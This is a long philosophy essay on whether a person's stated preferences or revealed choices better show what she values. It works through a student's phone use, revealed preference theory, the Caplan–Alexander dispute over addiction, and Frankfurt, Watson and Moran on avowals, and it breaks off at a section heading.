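# Stated and revealed preferences as evidence of what a person values

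## Choices and statements as evidence of what a person wants

People often say they want one thing and repeatedly choose another. Anyone trying to act on their wishes then has conflicting evidence from their stated preferences, which are what they say they want when asked, and their revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Economists face this conflict when they judge whether a policy leaves people better off, and engineers face it when they rank a social media feed by its users' past clicks. Philosophers also ask whether a person's word about what she wants has an authority that an observer's inference lacks.

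In a hypothetical case, an observer knows only that a student says she wants to finish her degree and that her phone shows two hours of short videos every night.

### What could explain the mismatch

At least six explanations fit those two facts.

1. She values the videos more than the degree. Her talk about the degree is habit, or a wish that costs her nothing to voice.
2. She gives in to temptation. At noon she means to study, and at ten in the evening, phone in hand, she doesn't. (Economists model one form of this as present bias, extra weight on costs and benefits that fall now.)
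3. She is too tired to study. By that hour her real alternatives are the videos and staring at a page.
4. She misjudges how long she watches. She thinks it is half an hour, which would leave plenty of time for coursework.
5. She said what her listener expected. Perhaps her tutor was asking.
6. The app chose what she would find hard to leave.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the mix can change from night to night. Which evidence to doubt depends on the explanation. If she spoke to please her tutor, her words are misleading, but what she watched may be a fair guide to what she wants. Her words may be the fair guide if she was tired or tempted, because then her viewing is misleading.

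Misjudgement is the easiest explanation to check, because phones log screen time. *Likes and impulsivity* compared people's estimates of their screen time with the logged figure. It found that 71% guessed too high, 17% guessed too low, and 12% picked the right range. A meta-analysis cited in *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* found that fewer than one self-report in ten was within 5% of the logged time. But misjudgement could explain the student's two hours only if she guessed too low, and most people in *Likes and impulsivity* guessed too high. Among the 495 adolescents in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, logged social media use did exceed past-year self-reports, but only by an average of twelve minutes (1.64 hours against 1.44). Some people's errors are much larger than the average, but misjudgement seems unlikely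 to explain all of her two hours.

Temptation is harder to detect, since a log of hours looks the same whether or not the person regrets them. *Taming the endless scroll?*, a 2026 literature review, describes a study that measured TikTok "self-control failure", meaning use that conflicts with a person's valued goals or tasks, separately from how much the person used the app. Among 222 university students, putting off bedtime correlated with self-control failure at r = 0.259 and with general use at r = 0.055. Even the larger correlation accounts for under 7% of the variation, so it supports only tentative conclusions. It does suggest that two students with identical logs can differ in whether their viewing conflicts with something they care about. A researcher would have to learn the students' goals to tell them apart.

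As for tiredness, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. If tiredness keeps the student on her phone, her choice at eleven at night is not the best guide to what she wants, just as a radiologist's last reading of the day is not the best guide to what the radiologist knows. Tiredness and temptation may also reinforce each other. *Longitudinal associations between problematic TikTok use and academic performance* proposes that endless scrolling makes students decide repeatedly whether to return to their coursework, and that each act of resistance leaves less self-control for the next. The paper takes this idea from an existing theory of self-control and uses it to frame its study of Chinese undergraduates.

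She may have told her listener what he wanted to hear. *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children* lists social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, along with faulty recall among the weaknesses of self-reported media use. The same bias could have affected her answer, since wanting a degree is a very respectable thing for a student to say.

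An app's design may also explain why people's choices differ from what they say they want. In a preliminary finding in February 2026, the European Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system as addictive features of TikTok (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). TikTok strongly rejected the finding (Tamsut, 2026, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*). *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the quality of news that Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted with the quality of what they engaged with in a mock-up of social media. Of the 38 who passed the attention check and regularly got news from social media, 34 showed a gap. The 20 whose interviews the researchers analysed said that they cared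 about quality but the algorithm ranked content for engagement (clicks, watch time and other measured use). They may be right, but people also have a motive to blame the feed for clicks that embarrass them.

### The terms, applied to the student

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation. The comparison is often left implicit, as when a student says "I want to finish my degree" and means that she ranks finishing above not finishing. Her phone use may suggest that she also ranks an evening of videos above an evening of coursework. The two rankings conflict only if enough of those evenings would keep her from finishing, and she is inconsistent only if she knows that.

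So what an observer can infer from a choice depends a good deal on how finely they describe the options. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer. Its author has no general preference between them because it depends on the time of day, the food and the weather, so a proper description of the options has to include everything that matters to the person choosing. The description "videos over coursework" leaves out the hour, how tired the person is and how soon the next deadline is.

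Her stated preference is for finishing, which is what she says she prefers when asked. Her revealed preference is the ranking that an observer infers from her choices, and it puts videos first. (Economists have a formal theory of when a series of choices fits a single ranking.) That ranking covers only the options open to her. Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, gives the example of housing. Many North American cities offer little except detached houses, so a family that buys one has not shown that it would turn down a different kind of home. Hawkins also grants that people can say whatever they like in a survey.

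An avowal is a first-person declaration of what one wants or values, made as the speaker's own stance and not as an observation about herself. When the student says "I want to finish my degree", she is normally making an avowal. "Going by the last month, I seem to prefer videos" is a report, which her flatmate could have made from the same log. Both count as stated preferences if she says them in answer to a question, which is one reason arguments about "what people say" so often go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between treating such answers as introspective reports, which draw on a person's privileged access to her own mind, and treating them as verbal behaviour, on a par with everything else she does. On the behavioural reading, "I want to finish my degree" is something the student tends to say in front of tutors, and it has no special status as evidence compared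 with what she watches in an evening.

A person endorses a desire or a choice if, on reflection, she approves of having or making it. A deeper aim is one that she endorses and wants her other choices to serve. The student says that finishing the degree is a deeper aim of hers. It may be, but the reliability of her statement is part of what is in dispute.

A disowned aim is one that a person's behaviour seems to serve but that she rejects as not hers. Somebody who looked through the student's phone might conclude that she aims to avoid her coursework, and she would deny it. Philosophers describe this conflict using second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, a lazy person may prefer not to have a preference for avoiding work. The student is in that position if she feels drawn to the videos and wishes she weren't. Her denial doesn't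 prove that the aim isn't hers, since people also disown aims they do have when those aims make them look bad.

### Prediction, welfare and what she values

Whether her words or her viewing are the better evidence depends on whether an observer wants to know what she will do next, what would be good for her, or what she values. People who argue about stated and revealed preferences often shift from one of these questions to another.

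Little else predicts her viewing as well as the log does. If she has watched two hours of videos every night, she will probably watch two hours tomorrow, whichever of the six explanations is true. Her statements improve the prediction mainly when conditions are about to change, for instance when she says she will delete the app on Sunday.

But a good forecast of what a person will do may not show what that person wants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It keeps the milk from running out, but the owner has a weakness for Doritos, which he used to manage by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them, and he eats far more than he wants to. It predicts his eating well, but the manufacturer had promised a machine that learns his preferences. Morewedge, Mullainathan and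 colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of real algorithms in *Human bias in algorithm design*, arguing that algorithms that learn from behaviour fail to reflect preferences wherever psychological biases affect what people do.

*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) uses missed court dates in New York City to show how an official can predict people's behaviour well but misread what they want. In one analysis, 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear. The courts threatened them with arrest warrants, on the assumption that people who skip court want to skip it. Researchers then redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, and failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points, about 15% of the original rate. Evidently, at least some of the absentees had been confused. But around 40% still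 stayed away, and the experiment does not show how many of them were unwilling to attend and how many had some other trouble.

Her welfare, meaning what would be good for her, is a separate matter, and her words can be as poor a guide to it as her phone use. She might want the degree because she promised her father she would get it, yet be miserable every day she works on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences reflect concern for other people, social justice and moral commitments as well as one's own good, and choices follow all of these, so nobody can tie preference closely to both welfare and choice.

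Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, traces the trouble to an ambiguity in the word "prefer". Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. She prefers water to wine if the word covers everything that moves her, including the promise. Fanciullo calls this a behavioural preference, and by definition it always matches her choice. But "prefer" can also cover only what attracts her, and in that sense she does not prefer water. Fanciullo calls this second kind a genuine preference and argues that only it bears closely on welfare. Choices are bad evidence of genuine preferences because people choose things that don't attract them, such as going to the dentist or to early meetings. Asking people is better but still unreliable, because they are often mistaken about their own feelings.

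Under this distinction, the student may well prefer the videos on many nights in the sense of being more attracted to them, and on Fanciullo's account getting them does her at least some good while she watches. Coursework may attract her as little as a trip to the dentist. It would not follow that she values the videos more, because what a person values depends on what she would stand by on reflection, and people stand by many things that hold little attraction for them on a given night.

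Neither record is enough on its own to answer this last question. Her phone would show the same two hours under all six explanations, and a student who cares about the degree would say the same sentence as one who is trying to keep her tutor happy. An observer with only the log and the sentence cannot tell these students apart.

### Three positions

Three positions give different answers about what she values.

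- Choices show what people value: what a person repeatedly picks, when she could have picked something else, is better evidence of her ranking than anything she says about it.
- A person's own avowals have authority: when she sincerely declares what she wants, her word has a standing that no inference from her behaviour can have, because she is taking a stance and not guessing at a fact about herself.
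- Both are imperfect evidence of an underlying preference: her words and her choices are each a distorted sign of what she would prefer with the relevant facts and without errors of reasoning, which is her informed preference.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) treats choices as imperfect evidence of what a person wants. It attributes behaviour to both her "normative preferences" and other factors, including analytic errors, impulses, inattention, passivity and misinformation. It defines normative preferences as those that represent her true interests. This turns a question about what she values into one about what is good for her, and the change is easy to miss. What a person values and what is good for her may rarely differ for a worker choosing a pension fund, but they do differ for the student who made a promise to her father.

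## The view that choices show what people value

On this view, how the student uses her phone is better evidence of what she values than what she says about her degree. She repeatedly gives up evenings of coursework to watch videos. Telling her tutor that she wants to finish takes only one sentence, so it would be the easy way to mislead him, or herself, if she wanted to.

People also have reasons to misrepresent what they value. In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) says few alcoholics will admit that they put drink ahead of their families and careers, and he thinks this is because drinkers who sound sorry and promise to change are treated more leniently. Surveys have a milder version of this problem because people don't have to give anything up to answer a question. What they say they would pay often differs from what they do pay (hypothetical bias).

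Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), add that people hide their motives from themselves, because someone who believes a flattering account of her own motives tells it more convincingly. One of their examples is education. At many universities, anyone can sit in on lectures without enrolling, but hardly anyone does, which Simler and Hanson take as a sign that students want the credential more than the learning. If they are right, a student can sincerely say that she loves her subject and be wrong.

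These are good reasons not to take people at their word, but they don't yet show which of the student's choices to rely on. She also enrolled, paid her fees and turned up for her exams, all of which took far more money or effort than making a statement. An observer who trusts choices needs a way to tell whether they are consistent with one another.

### When a set of choices fits one ranking

Between 1938 and 1967, economists worked out an exact account of how choices show what people value. Before that, they explained purchases by saying that consumers maximise utility, a quantity nobody knew how to measure. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Paul Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics and work from observable behaviour alone. In 1938, Samuelson proposed comparing what a person bought with what she could have bought instead. If she buys one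 bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice ranks the first above the second. She should then never buy the second bundle when she could afford the first.

Suppose she buys only apples and loaves of bread, and write (1,2) for one apple and two loaves. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2. She buys (1,2) for 1×1 + 2×2 = 5. The bundle (2,1) would have cost 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, so she could have bought it with money to spare. On Tuesday the prices swap, so an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1. She buys (2,1) for 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, although (1,2) would have cost only 4.

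Oddly, she bought more of each good on the day it cost more. Her purchase on Monday implies that she prefers (1,2) to (2,1), but her purchase on Tuesday implies the opposite, so no single ranking fits both. This argument assumes that she would always like a little more of something. Without that assumption, a person who didn't care what she ate could buy either bundle on either day.

Samuelson's condition compares bundles two at a time, which isn't enough to rule out cyclic preferences when there are three or more goods. For example, a shopper makes three trips, each at different prices, and chooses among bundles A = (2,1,0), B = (0,2,1) and C = (1,0,2).

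| Prices of the three goods | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,2) | 5 | 4 | 6 | A |
| (2,2,1) | 6 | 5 | 4 | B |
| (1,2,2) | 4 | 6 | 5 | C |

She never reverses herself on any pair. When she buys A she could have had B but not C, when she buys B she could have had C but not A, and when she buys C she could have had A but not B. Yet her choices put A above B, B above C, and C above A, so no ranking can fit them. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition to rule out circles of any length. This mattered, Beck explains, because with the stronger condition a theory built only on choices had the same implications for consumer demand as the older theory built on rankings and utility.

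Sydney Afriat's contribution, in 1967, was a method for actual data, which always come as a finite list of purchases. Give each purchased bundle *i* a number *U*ᵢ for its place in the ranking, and give each trip a positive number λᵢ, roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to her on that trip. Some ranking on which she always prefers more to less fits the whole list exactly when numbers exist such that, for every pair of purchases *i* and *j*,

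*U*ⱼ ≤ *U*ᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of *j* at trip *i*'s prices − cost of *i* at trip *i*'s prices).

For the apples and bread, Monday's trip requires *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − λ₁, because (2,1) cost 1 less than what she bought. Tuesday's requires *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − λ₂. Adding the two gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive. When numbers that satisfy the inequalities do exist, an economist can use them to build a utility function and predict what the person would buy at prices not yet observed. The revealed preference programme began as an attempt to get rid of utility and, as Beck notes, ended up with tools for deriving it.

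The condition tests whether some ranking would produce these choices. Passing doesn't show that the ranking reflects what the person cares about, and several rankings usually fit the same choices. The student passes whether or not she regrets her evenings. Failing doesn't prove that a person's values are inconsistent either, since the shopper, for example, may have had a guest on Tuesday who liked apples.

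### Summaries of choice and hidden motives

People use "revealed preference" for two different claims. The weaker one is that a "preference" in an economic model is only a summary of what someone chooses. The stronger one is that choices show a person's real motives, including motives she denies.

The best-known defence of the modest thesis is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), which the economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had circulated since 2005. They argue that economists and psychologists ask different questions. In their view, an economist wants to know how people's choices change when prices, incomes or rules change. Her model doesn't describe what goes on in anyone's head, so a brain scan can't refute it. They still accept that psychology can be useful in economics, as *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out.

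The philosopher Johanna Thoma has recently defended the modest thesis. According to Beck, Thoma sees three advantages in treating the mind as a black box: it keeps economics clearly separate from psychology and neuroscience, it avoids relying on psychological theories that may turn out to be false, and it lets economics apply to anyone who chooses consistently, whatever process led to the choice. Beck replies that economists could have all three advantages while still treating preferences as mental states, provided that they define those states by what the states do and make no claims about how the brain realises them.

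Other critics doubt that economists really do without mental states. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal, and that economists already make meaningful use of evidence other than choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, think economists should treat preferences much as physicists treat electrons, as real things that nobody observes directly. Another objection is that if preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. On her view, a preference can explain many choices by bringing them under one pattern, without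 causing any of them.

These disputes are about how to do economics. Someone could take either side without forming any opinion about the student's motives, whereas the strong thesis is a claim about people like her.

Caplan's version draws on Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who held that a diagnosis of mental illness is a moral judgement in medical language. Caplan restates this in terms of consumer theory, which explains behaviour by what people want (preferences) and what they are able to get (constraints). For Caplan, flu is a constraint because it limits what a person can do, while alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods. He describes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as a strong dislike of work combined with a strong taste for variety, and observes that nobody accuses a diagnosed boy of forgetting to play video games. He writes on Econlib (2018)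 that "I can't come to your party" usually means "I would rather do something else", and he thinks "I can't stop drinking" usually means something similar.

Simler and Hanson instead start with the motive people give for an activity, such as learning, and look for behaviour it fails to explain. Then they look for a less flattering motive that explains the behaviour better. They are comparing hypotheses, and they use a good deal of evidence besides the choices themselves, such as what employers pay for. Their argument is also a reason not to take choices at face value. If people study, give to charity and go to the doctor partly for show, their choices can mislead others about what they value as much as their statements can.

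The modest thesis doesn't support the strong one. Suppose someone argues that economists have shown that choices reveal preferences, that an alcoholic chooses to drink, and that he therefore prefers drink to his family. On the modest thesis, this conclusion means only that he drinks when he could do otherwise, which was already known. It seems to reveal how he feels only because "prefer" has its everyday meaning there. Beck points out that an economist can hold the modest thesis and still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, meaning something about her own mind, as long as she remembers that she uses the word differently at work. Fanciullo's behavioural preferences support the same point, because they match a person's choices by definition, and a definition can't supply evidence about what moves someone.

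Both camps seem to recognize the gap. In a post on Econlib (2006), Caplan agreed with Gul and Pesendorfer that a finding in one field can't contradict a finding in another if the two are about entirely different things, as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complained that they come close to putting economics beyond the reach of psychology by definition. He has to reject that separation because his own thesis is about what alcoholics want. Thoma treats the search for motives as a further inquiry. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), she recommends first finding the pattern in someone's choices and then asking which mental states best explain it. She expects these to be mostly attitudes to particular features of the options, and seldom an all-things-considered ranking. Caplan can use the modest thesis to get good measurements, such as how far drinking falls when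 the price rises, but his opponents have to explain those measurements too.

### Choices depend on beliefs

The main objection applies to both theses, and Amartya Sen and Daniel Hausman are among the best-known critics of revealed preference. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a person who would rather accept an invitation to tea than go home. When the host offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she goes home. Formally, she has broken the consistency condition, because she chose tea over going home and then reversed that choice when another option was added. But her tastes needn't have changed, because she learned something about her host from the new offer.

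In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman rejects the idea that choices can define preferences. His example is Romeo, who finds Juliet drugged in the tomb, believes she is dead, and takes poison. An observer who knew that Juliet would wake, and who inferred Romeo's preference from his choice, would wrongly conclude that he would rather die than live with her.

The argument runs as follows.

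1. What people choose depends on what they want and on what they believe about their options.
2. So one choice can come from different combinations of wants and beliefs. Romeo's poison fits a man who knows that Juliet is alive and would rather be dead than with her. It also fits a man who wants nothing more than to live with her and thinks she is gone.
3. A record of choices contains what the person did and leaves out what the person believed.
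4. The record therefore reveals a preference only to an observer who already knows the relevant beliefs.

An observer who also tries to infer beliefs from choices has the same difficulty, because the inference depends on what the person wants. We can infer from Romeo's drinking poison that he thinks Juliet is dead, but only if we already know that he would want to live with her if she were alive.

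Almost everyone accepts that choices depend on beliefs, but defenders of the view dispute how much this damages it. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts what she calls a limited mentalism, in which economists must consider what people believe when describing the options but can then go back to studying choices. Romeo, for example, believed he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and when the options are described that way, his choice reveals that he preferred death. Beck reports Thoma's two rules for such descriptions. They must be consistent with what the chooser believes about the available actions and their consequences, and they must include any feature if believing it absent would sometimes lead the chooser to choose differently.

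Beck objects to the rule about features that make a difference. In Thoma's example, a woman drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to keep her nerves down. The description of her options should include the meeting but not the colour of the cup. The obvious explanation is that she cares about her nerves and not about the cup. Beck concludes that Thoma is using information about what motivates people but calling it something else.

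Thoma could fairly reply that her rule concerns only what changes the choice, which an economist can often learn by observation. But the economist has to observe the right days. Beck notes that an observer who sees the woman only on days without a meeting will record a plain preference for coffee over tea. That summary fits every choice observed so far but will fail on the first day she has a meeting. In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma recommends describing the options finely enough to capture the choices in the setting of interest, without expecting the descriptions to match anyone's thoughts.

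For much of economics this seems good enough. Most people who buy avocados know they are buying avocados, and the few who mistake wasabi for avocado won't affect a sales forecast much. The student is a harder case because her beliefs are part of what the observer is trying to find out. If she believes she will fail her exam whatever she does, the coursework will look useless to her, and she may watch videos all evening even though she badly wants the degree. To rule this out, the observer has to ask her or find evidence other than the log. Thoma's defence allows for that evidence, but allowing for it means accepting that the student's choices alone don't show what she wants.

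Caplan could give a bolder answer, because he treats some beliefs as choices. His main examples are religious and political beliefs. Most believers adjust their opinions to the evidence in the rest of their lives, so he finds it natural to think that they relax their standards where a belief gives them identity and meaning. He extends this to some delusions, which he thinks can make a person feel more important. On this view, the student might believe the exam is hopeless because that belief gives her an excuse not to study.

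She may well have chosen the belief, and convenient beliefs are common, but an observer can't assume that she did. The observer would need to know that she could have believed otherwise and that she benefited from not doing so, and the log contains neither fact. False beliefs aren't always comforting either, as Romeo's belief that Juliet was dead shows.

### What a threat can show

A choice also reveals little if the person had no alternative. Caplan replies that we can tell preferences from constraints by testing whether incentives alone can change the behaviour. Under this test, an alcoholic who stops drinking when someone points a gun at him was able to stop all along and preferred not to, whereas a paralysed man can't walk even at gunpoint. A summary of the debate on Econlib gives the similar example that a diabetic can't normalise her insulin at gunpoint without treatment, but a person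 who overeats can put down the doughnut.

Besides his thought experiment about a gun, Caplan cites studies finding that the consumption of hard drugs is quite sensitive to price. He also cites research on contingency management, in which clinics reward people for staying off a drug, and reports that a high proportion of heavy users will stop abruptly for a moderate sum. These findings are evidence against the view that addicts don't respond to incentives. If a modest payment keeps someone sober for a month, his claim that he can't stop is false in the sense he intends.

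The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has argued with Caplan about this for years. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* he agreed that neurobiology alone can't settle the matter, since genes and brain chemistry also underlie ordinary preferences. He disputes the line between preference and constraint, and in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* he begins with physical illness. A person in bed with flu could usually get up and go to work if somebody threatened to shoot her. By Caplan's test, she was able to work all along and preferred to stay in bed, so much of flu would count as an unusual preference for lying down.

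In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan answers that an illness can change a person's preferences and constrain them at the same time. Flu changes what he wants to do, but it also lowers the amount he can bench press, and the second effect makes it a constraint. He also complains that Alexander barely mentions the evidence on incentives.

The answer still counts flu as an illness, but it leaves a problem for anyone who wants to know what a person values. No one would infer that the flu patient places little value on her job because she stayed in bed. She chose between staying in bed and working with a fever. She would have liked to work without a fever, but that wasn't an option.

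The drinker may be in a similar position. On an ordinary evening he can drink, or he can stay sober and put up with hours of craving. Suppose he ranks his possible evenings like this:

sober without craving > drinking > sober with craving > being shot.

A man who craves alcohol drinks because the evening he would like best, sober and without the craving, isn't available to him. At gunpoint he stops, because he would rather endure the craving than die. These choices fit a single ranking, so they meet the consistency conditions of Samuelson, Houthakker and Afriat. His drinking also counts as a preference under Caplan's test, because he can stop when threatened. He is nevertheless telling the truth when he says he wishes he were sober.

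Caplan could reply that all choice works this way. Life is full of trade-offs, as he says, and plenty of people would like to be fit without exercising. Someone who wants sobriety only if he gives up nothing for it doesn't want it very much, and the incentive studies suggest that for many users abstaining isn't an enormous sacrifice. That is a fair reply to the drinker who claims he would do anything to stop. But it counts his craving as part of what he values, and he may see the craving as an obstacle to what he values. He would drink on the same evenings either way, so we can't tell from his drinking which description is right.

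Incentive studies also don't distinguish people who don't care about better health and a calmer family from people who care about them a great deal but keep giving in at the moment of choice. Both groups would respond to a reward for a week's abstinence, because the reward arrives soon and the other benefits arrive slowly. Some people in the second group even pay for commitment devices, which restrict what they can choose later. It is hard to see why they would do this if their later choices were the best guide to what they wanted.

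Caplan allows that models of present bias, or of a person with several competing selves, might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit. They don't fit a hard-core addict who only wants others to leave him alone with his habit, and Caplan thinks most serious mental disorders resemble the addict's case. But that addict's words and choices agree, since he says he wants the drug and takes it. The student, who says she wants to stop watching and finish her degree, is much more like the moderate user.

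## The view that a person's own avowals have authority

Suppose the student's tutor looks at her phone log and tells her that she evidently doesn't want the degree. She could answer with evidence, such as the fees she paid and the exams she sat. She could also just say, "But I do want it." People who think avowals have authority hold that with this second answer she takes a stand on what she is aiming at, which nobody else can do for her. They therefore regard it as more than another piece of evidence for the tutor to weigh against two hours of videos.

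Someone can hold that avowals have authority without thinking that people know themselves well. In experiments on choice blindness, people readily explain choices they never made, and a sensible defence of avowals cannot depend on denying such results. It has to show that a person's word has some standing that an observer's inference lacks, even when the observer has better data.

### Three addicts with the same habit

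Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, discusses people's attitudes to their own desires. First-order desires are about what to do, and second-order desires are about one's own desires. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. In his terms, a person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

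Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt contrasts him with a man who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. That man must already want to concentrate, since he couldn't coherently want to be moved by a desire he didn't have. The student may be like this second man. If she wants her desire to study to determine what she does at ten in the evening, then she wants to study, even on nights when she doesn't study.

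Frankfurt then imagines addicts who have the same physiological condition and always give in to their cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The willing addict is delighted with his and would do what he could to restore the craving if it weakened. A third addict has no view about which of his desires he should act on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and puts animals and very young children in the same class.

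An unwilling addict and addicts who don't oppose their own desire for the drug would have identical records of drug use, so an observer who inferred preferences from those records would give all of them the same ranking. But the unwilling addict has sided with his desire to abstain against his desire for the drug. Although both desires are literally his, taking sides makes the desire to abstain more truly his own. That is why he can say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug.

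Caplan would deny that real addicts are this helpless, and the student certainly isn't. Frankfurt's stipulation is still useful because it holds control fixed. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (Sripada, 2017) points out that the unwilling and the willing addict both lack control over what they do but differ in whether it expresses their selves. A person who could resist a craving can also wish that it would not lead her to act, though we may wonder how much she wishes it.

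Frankfurt allows that a person can want something without knowing it, or falsely believe that he doesn't want it, and that self-deception is as possible about second-order desires as about first-order ones. So on his account, authority belongs to the person's volition, and an avowal has authority only if it expresses that volition correctly.

### Valuing and desiring

A desire about desires doesn't obviously count for more than any other desire. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that second-order desires just add contenders to the conflict. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins, which would make him a wanton about those desires, and the same can happen at every higher level.

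Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He replied that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one desire, because he has then decided that no further question remains. Watson thinks this is arbitrary unless the commitment itself is what makes the desire the person's own. If it is, people can commit themselves directly to courses of action, and second-order desires become secondary. Watson's account seems truer to how people deliberate. A student deciding how to spend her evening usually asks whether her coursework is worth doing, rather than which of her desires she wants to act on.

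Watson's account separates valuing from desiring. To value something is to think it good or worthwhile, and people can desire things they don't value at all. He describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees even slight merit in the act. More often, people value what they desire, but desire it out of proportion to its value to them. A student may think an evening of videos is a decent way to relax, but be drawn to it far more strongly than that opinion warrants.

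"What she most wants" can therefore mean either what she desires most strongly or what she ranks highest. Caplan's examples concern the first meaning. On Watson's account, her values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

This definition gives a central place to what people say they value, but it also excludes many avowals. Watson notes that a desire can sway someone's judgement while it lasts. The student may sincerely say at ten at night that another hour of videos is worth it, though she thought otherwise at noon and will regret it by breakfast. He also warns that upbringing can produce attitudes that sound like values but are not. A person raised to think divorce wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage that she sees no reason to continue. The student's statement "I want to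 finish my degree" could express a similar attitude if she grew up in a family where everybody finished one and has never seen the point of it herself.

Watson says conduct also matters, because if a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value in the appropriate circumstances, that would disconfirm the claim that she held it. This is only a small concession to people who infer values from choices, since his test requires inclination, not success. A student who opens her laptop most evenings and gives up after ten minutes passes the test, but one who has never felt any inclination to do the work fails it, whatever she says.

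### Making up one's mind

On Watson's account, a friend who had listened to the student for long enough might know her values as well as she does. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) explains why her position would still differ from the friend's.

Moran begins with belief. Someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather rather than studying her own behaviour. Moran calls this transparency, meaning that a person answers a question about her own mind by considering what the belief is about. He uses "avowal" for a statement about one's own attitude that one reaches in this way.

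Many desires work similarly. A woman who asks herself whether she wants to change jobs will think about the jobs. If she learns that the new one involves heavier lifting in a more toxic workplace, she should stop wanting it, and if she still wants it, she may be baffled by herself. Hunger is different, since it comes over people whatever they think of eating. Moran holds that most of the desires people act on depend on reasons, as the desire to change jobs does.

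So when the tutor asks the student whether she wants the degree, she can answer by thinking about the degree, what it would be for and what it would take. If she concludes that she wants it, she has made up her mind, and her answer also reports what she wants. The tutor can only estimate her attitude, and he is wrong if his estimate doesn't match it.

One of Moran's examples shows what people would lack if they knew their own minds only by observation. A woman in therapy becomes convinced by the evidence, including her own thoughts and feelings, that she feels betrayed by someone close to her. Yet when she considers whether that person did betray her, she concludes that they didn't. So she can report the feeling without being able to avow it. Moran argues that she would be no better able to avow it even if she could read her own mind without error, because she would still be treating the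 feeling as a fact about somebody who happens to be her.

Moran also uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Near the gambling tables, the gambler looks to his resolution to hold him back. Given his history, the resolution is poor evidence of what he will do. And by checking how strong it is, he has already begun to give it up, because it is only as strong as his commitment to his reasons for stopping. Moran thinks the gambler can evade responsibility in two ways. He can dismiss his record, as if one more declaration cancelled it, or he can use it as an excuse, telling his family that they know the odds as well as he does.

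Avowals are not open to correction in the same way as an observer's report. If the student says "I'm going to bed at midnight", her flatmate doesn't contradict her by replying that she never keeps such resolutions. Moran takes the example from Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed that the contradiction would be "You won't, for I am going to stop you". But Moran adds that the student can't agree that she never keeps her resolutions and then calmly repeat the sentence. By declaring an intention, she also takes responsibility for the prediction that she will carry it out. Her phone log is therefore a challenge to her avowal, and she can meet it by changing her evenings, explaining them or giving up the aim.

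In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran responds to two critics who ask what is supposed to be wrong with being a spectator of oneself. Often nothing is wrong with it, and Moran's book accepts that such detachment is sometimes called for. A student who predicts that she will give in and check her phone, and so leaves it in the kitchen, is behaving sensibly. But she moves the phone because she intends to study, and she didn't form that intention by predicting what she would do.

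Another objection is that Moran treats people's attitudes as more intellectual than they are. People never deliberated about much of what they care about, such as a friend or a younger brother, and they might give poor reasons for caring if asked.

### Values a person does not have yet

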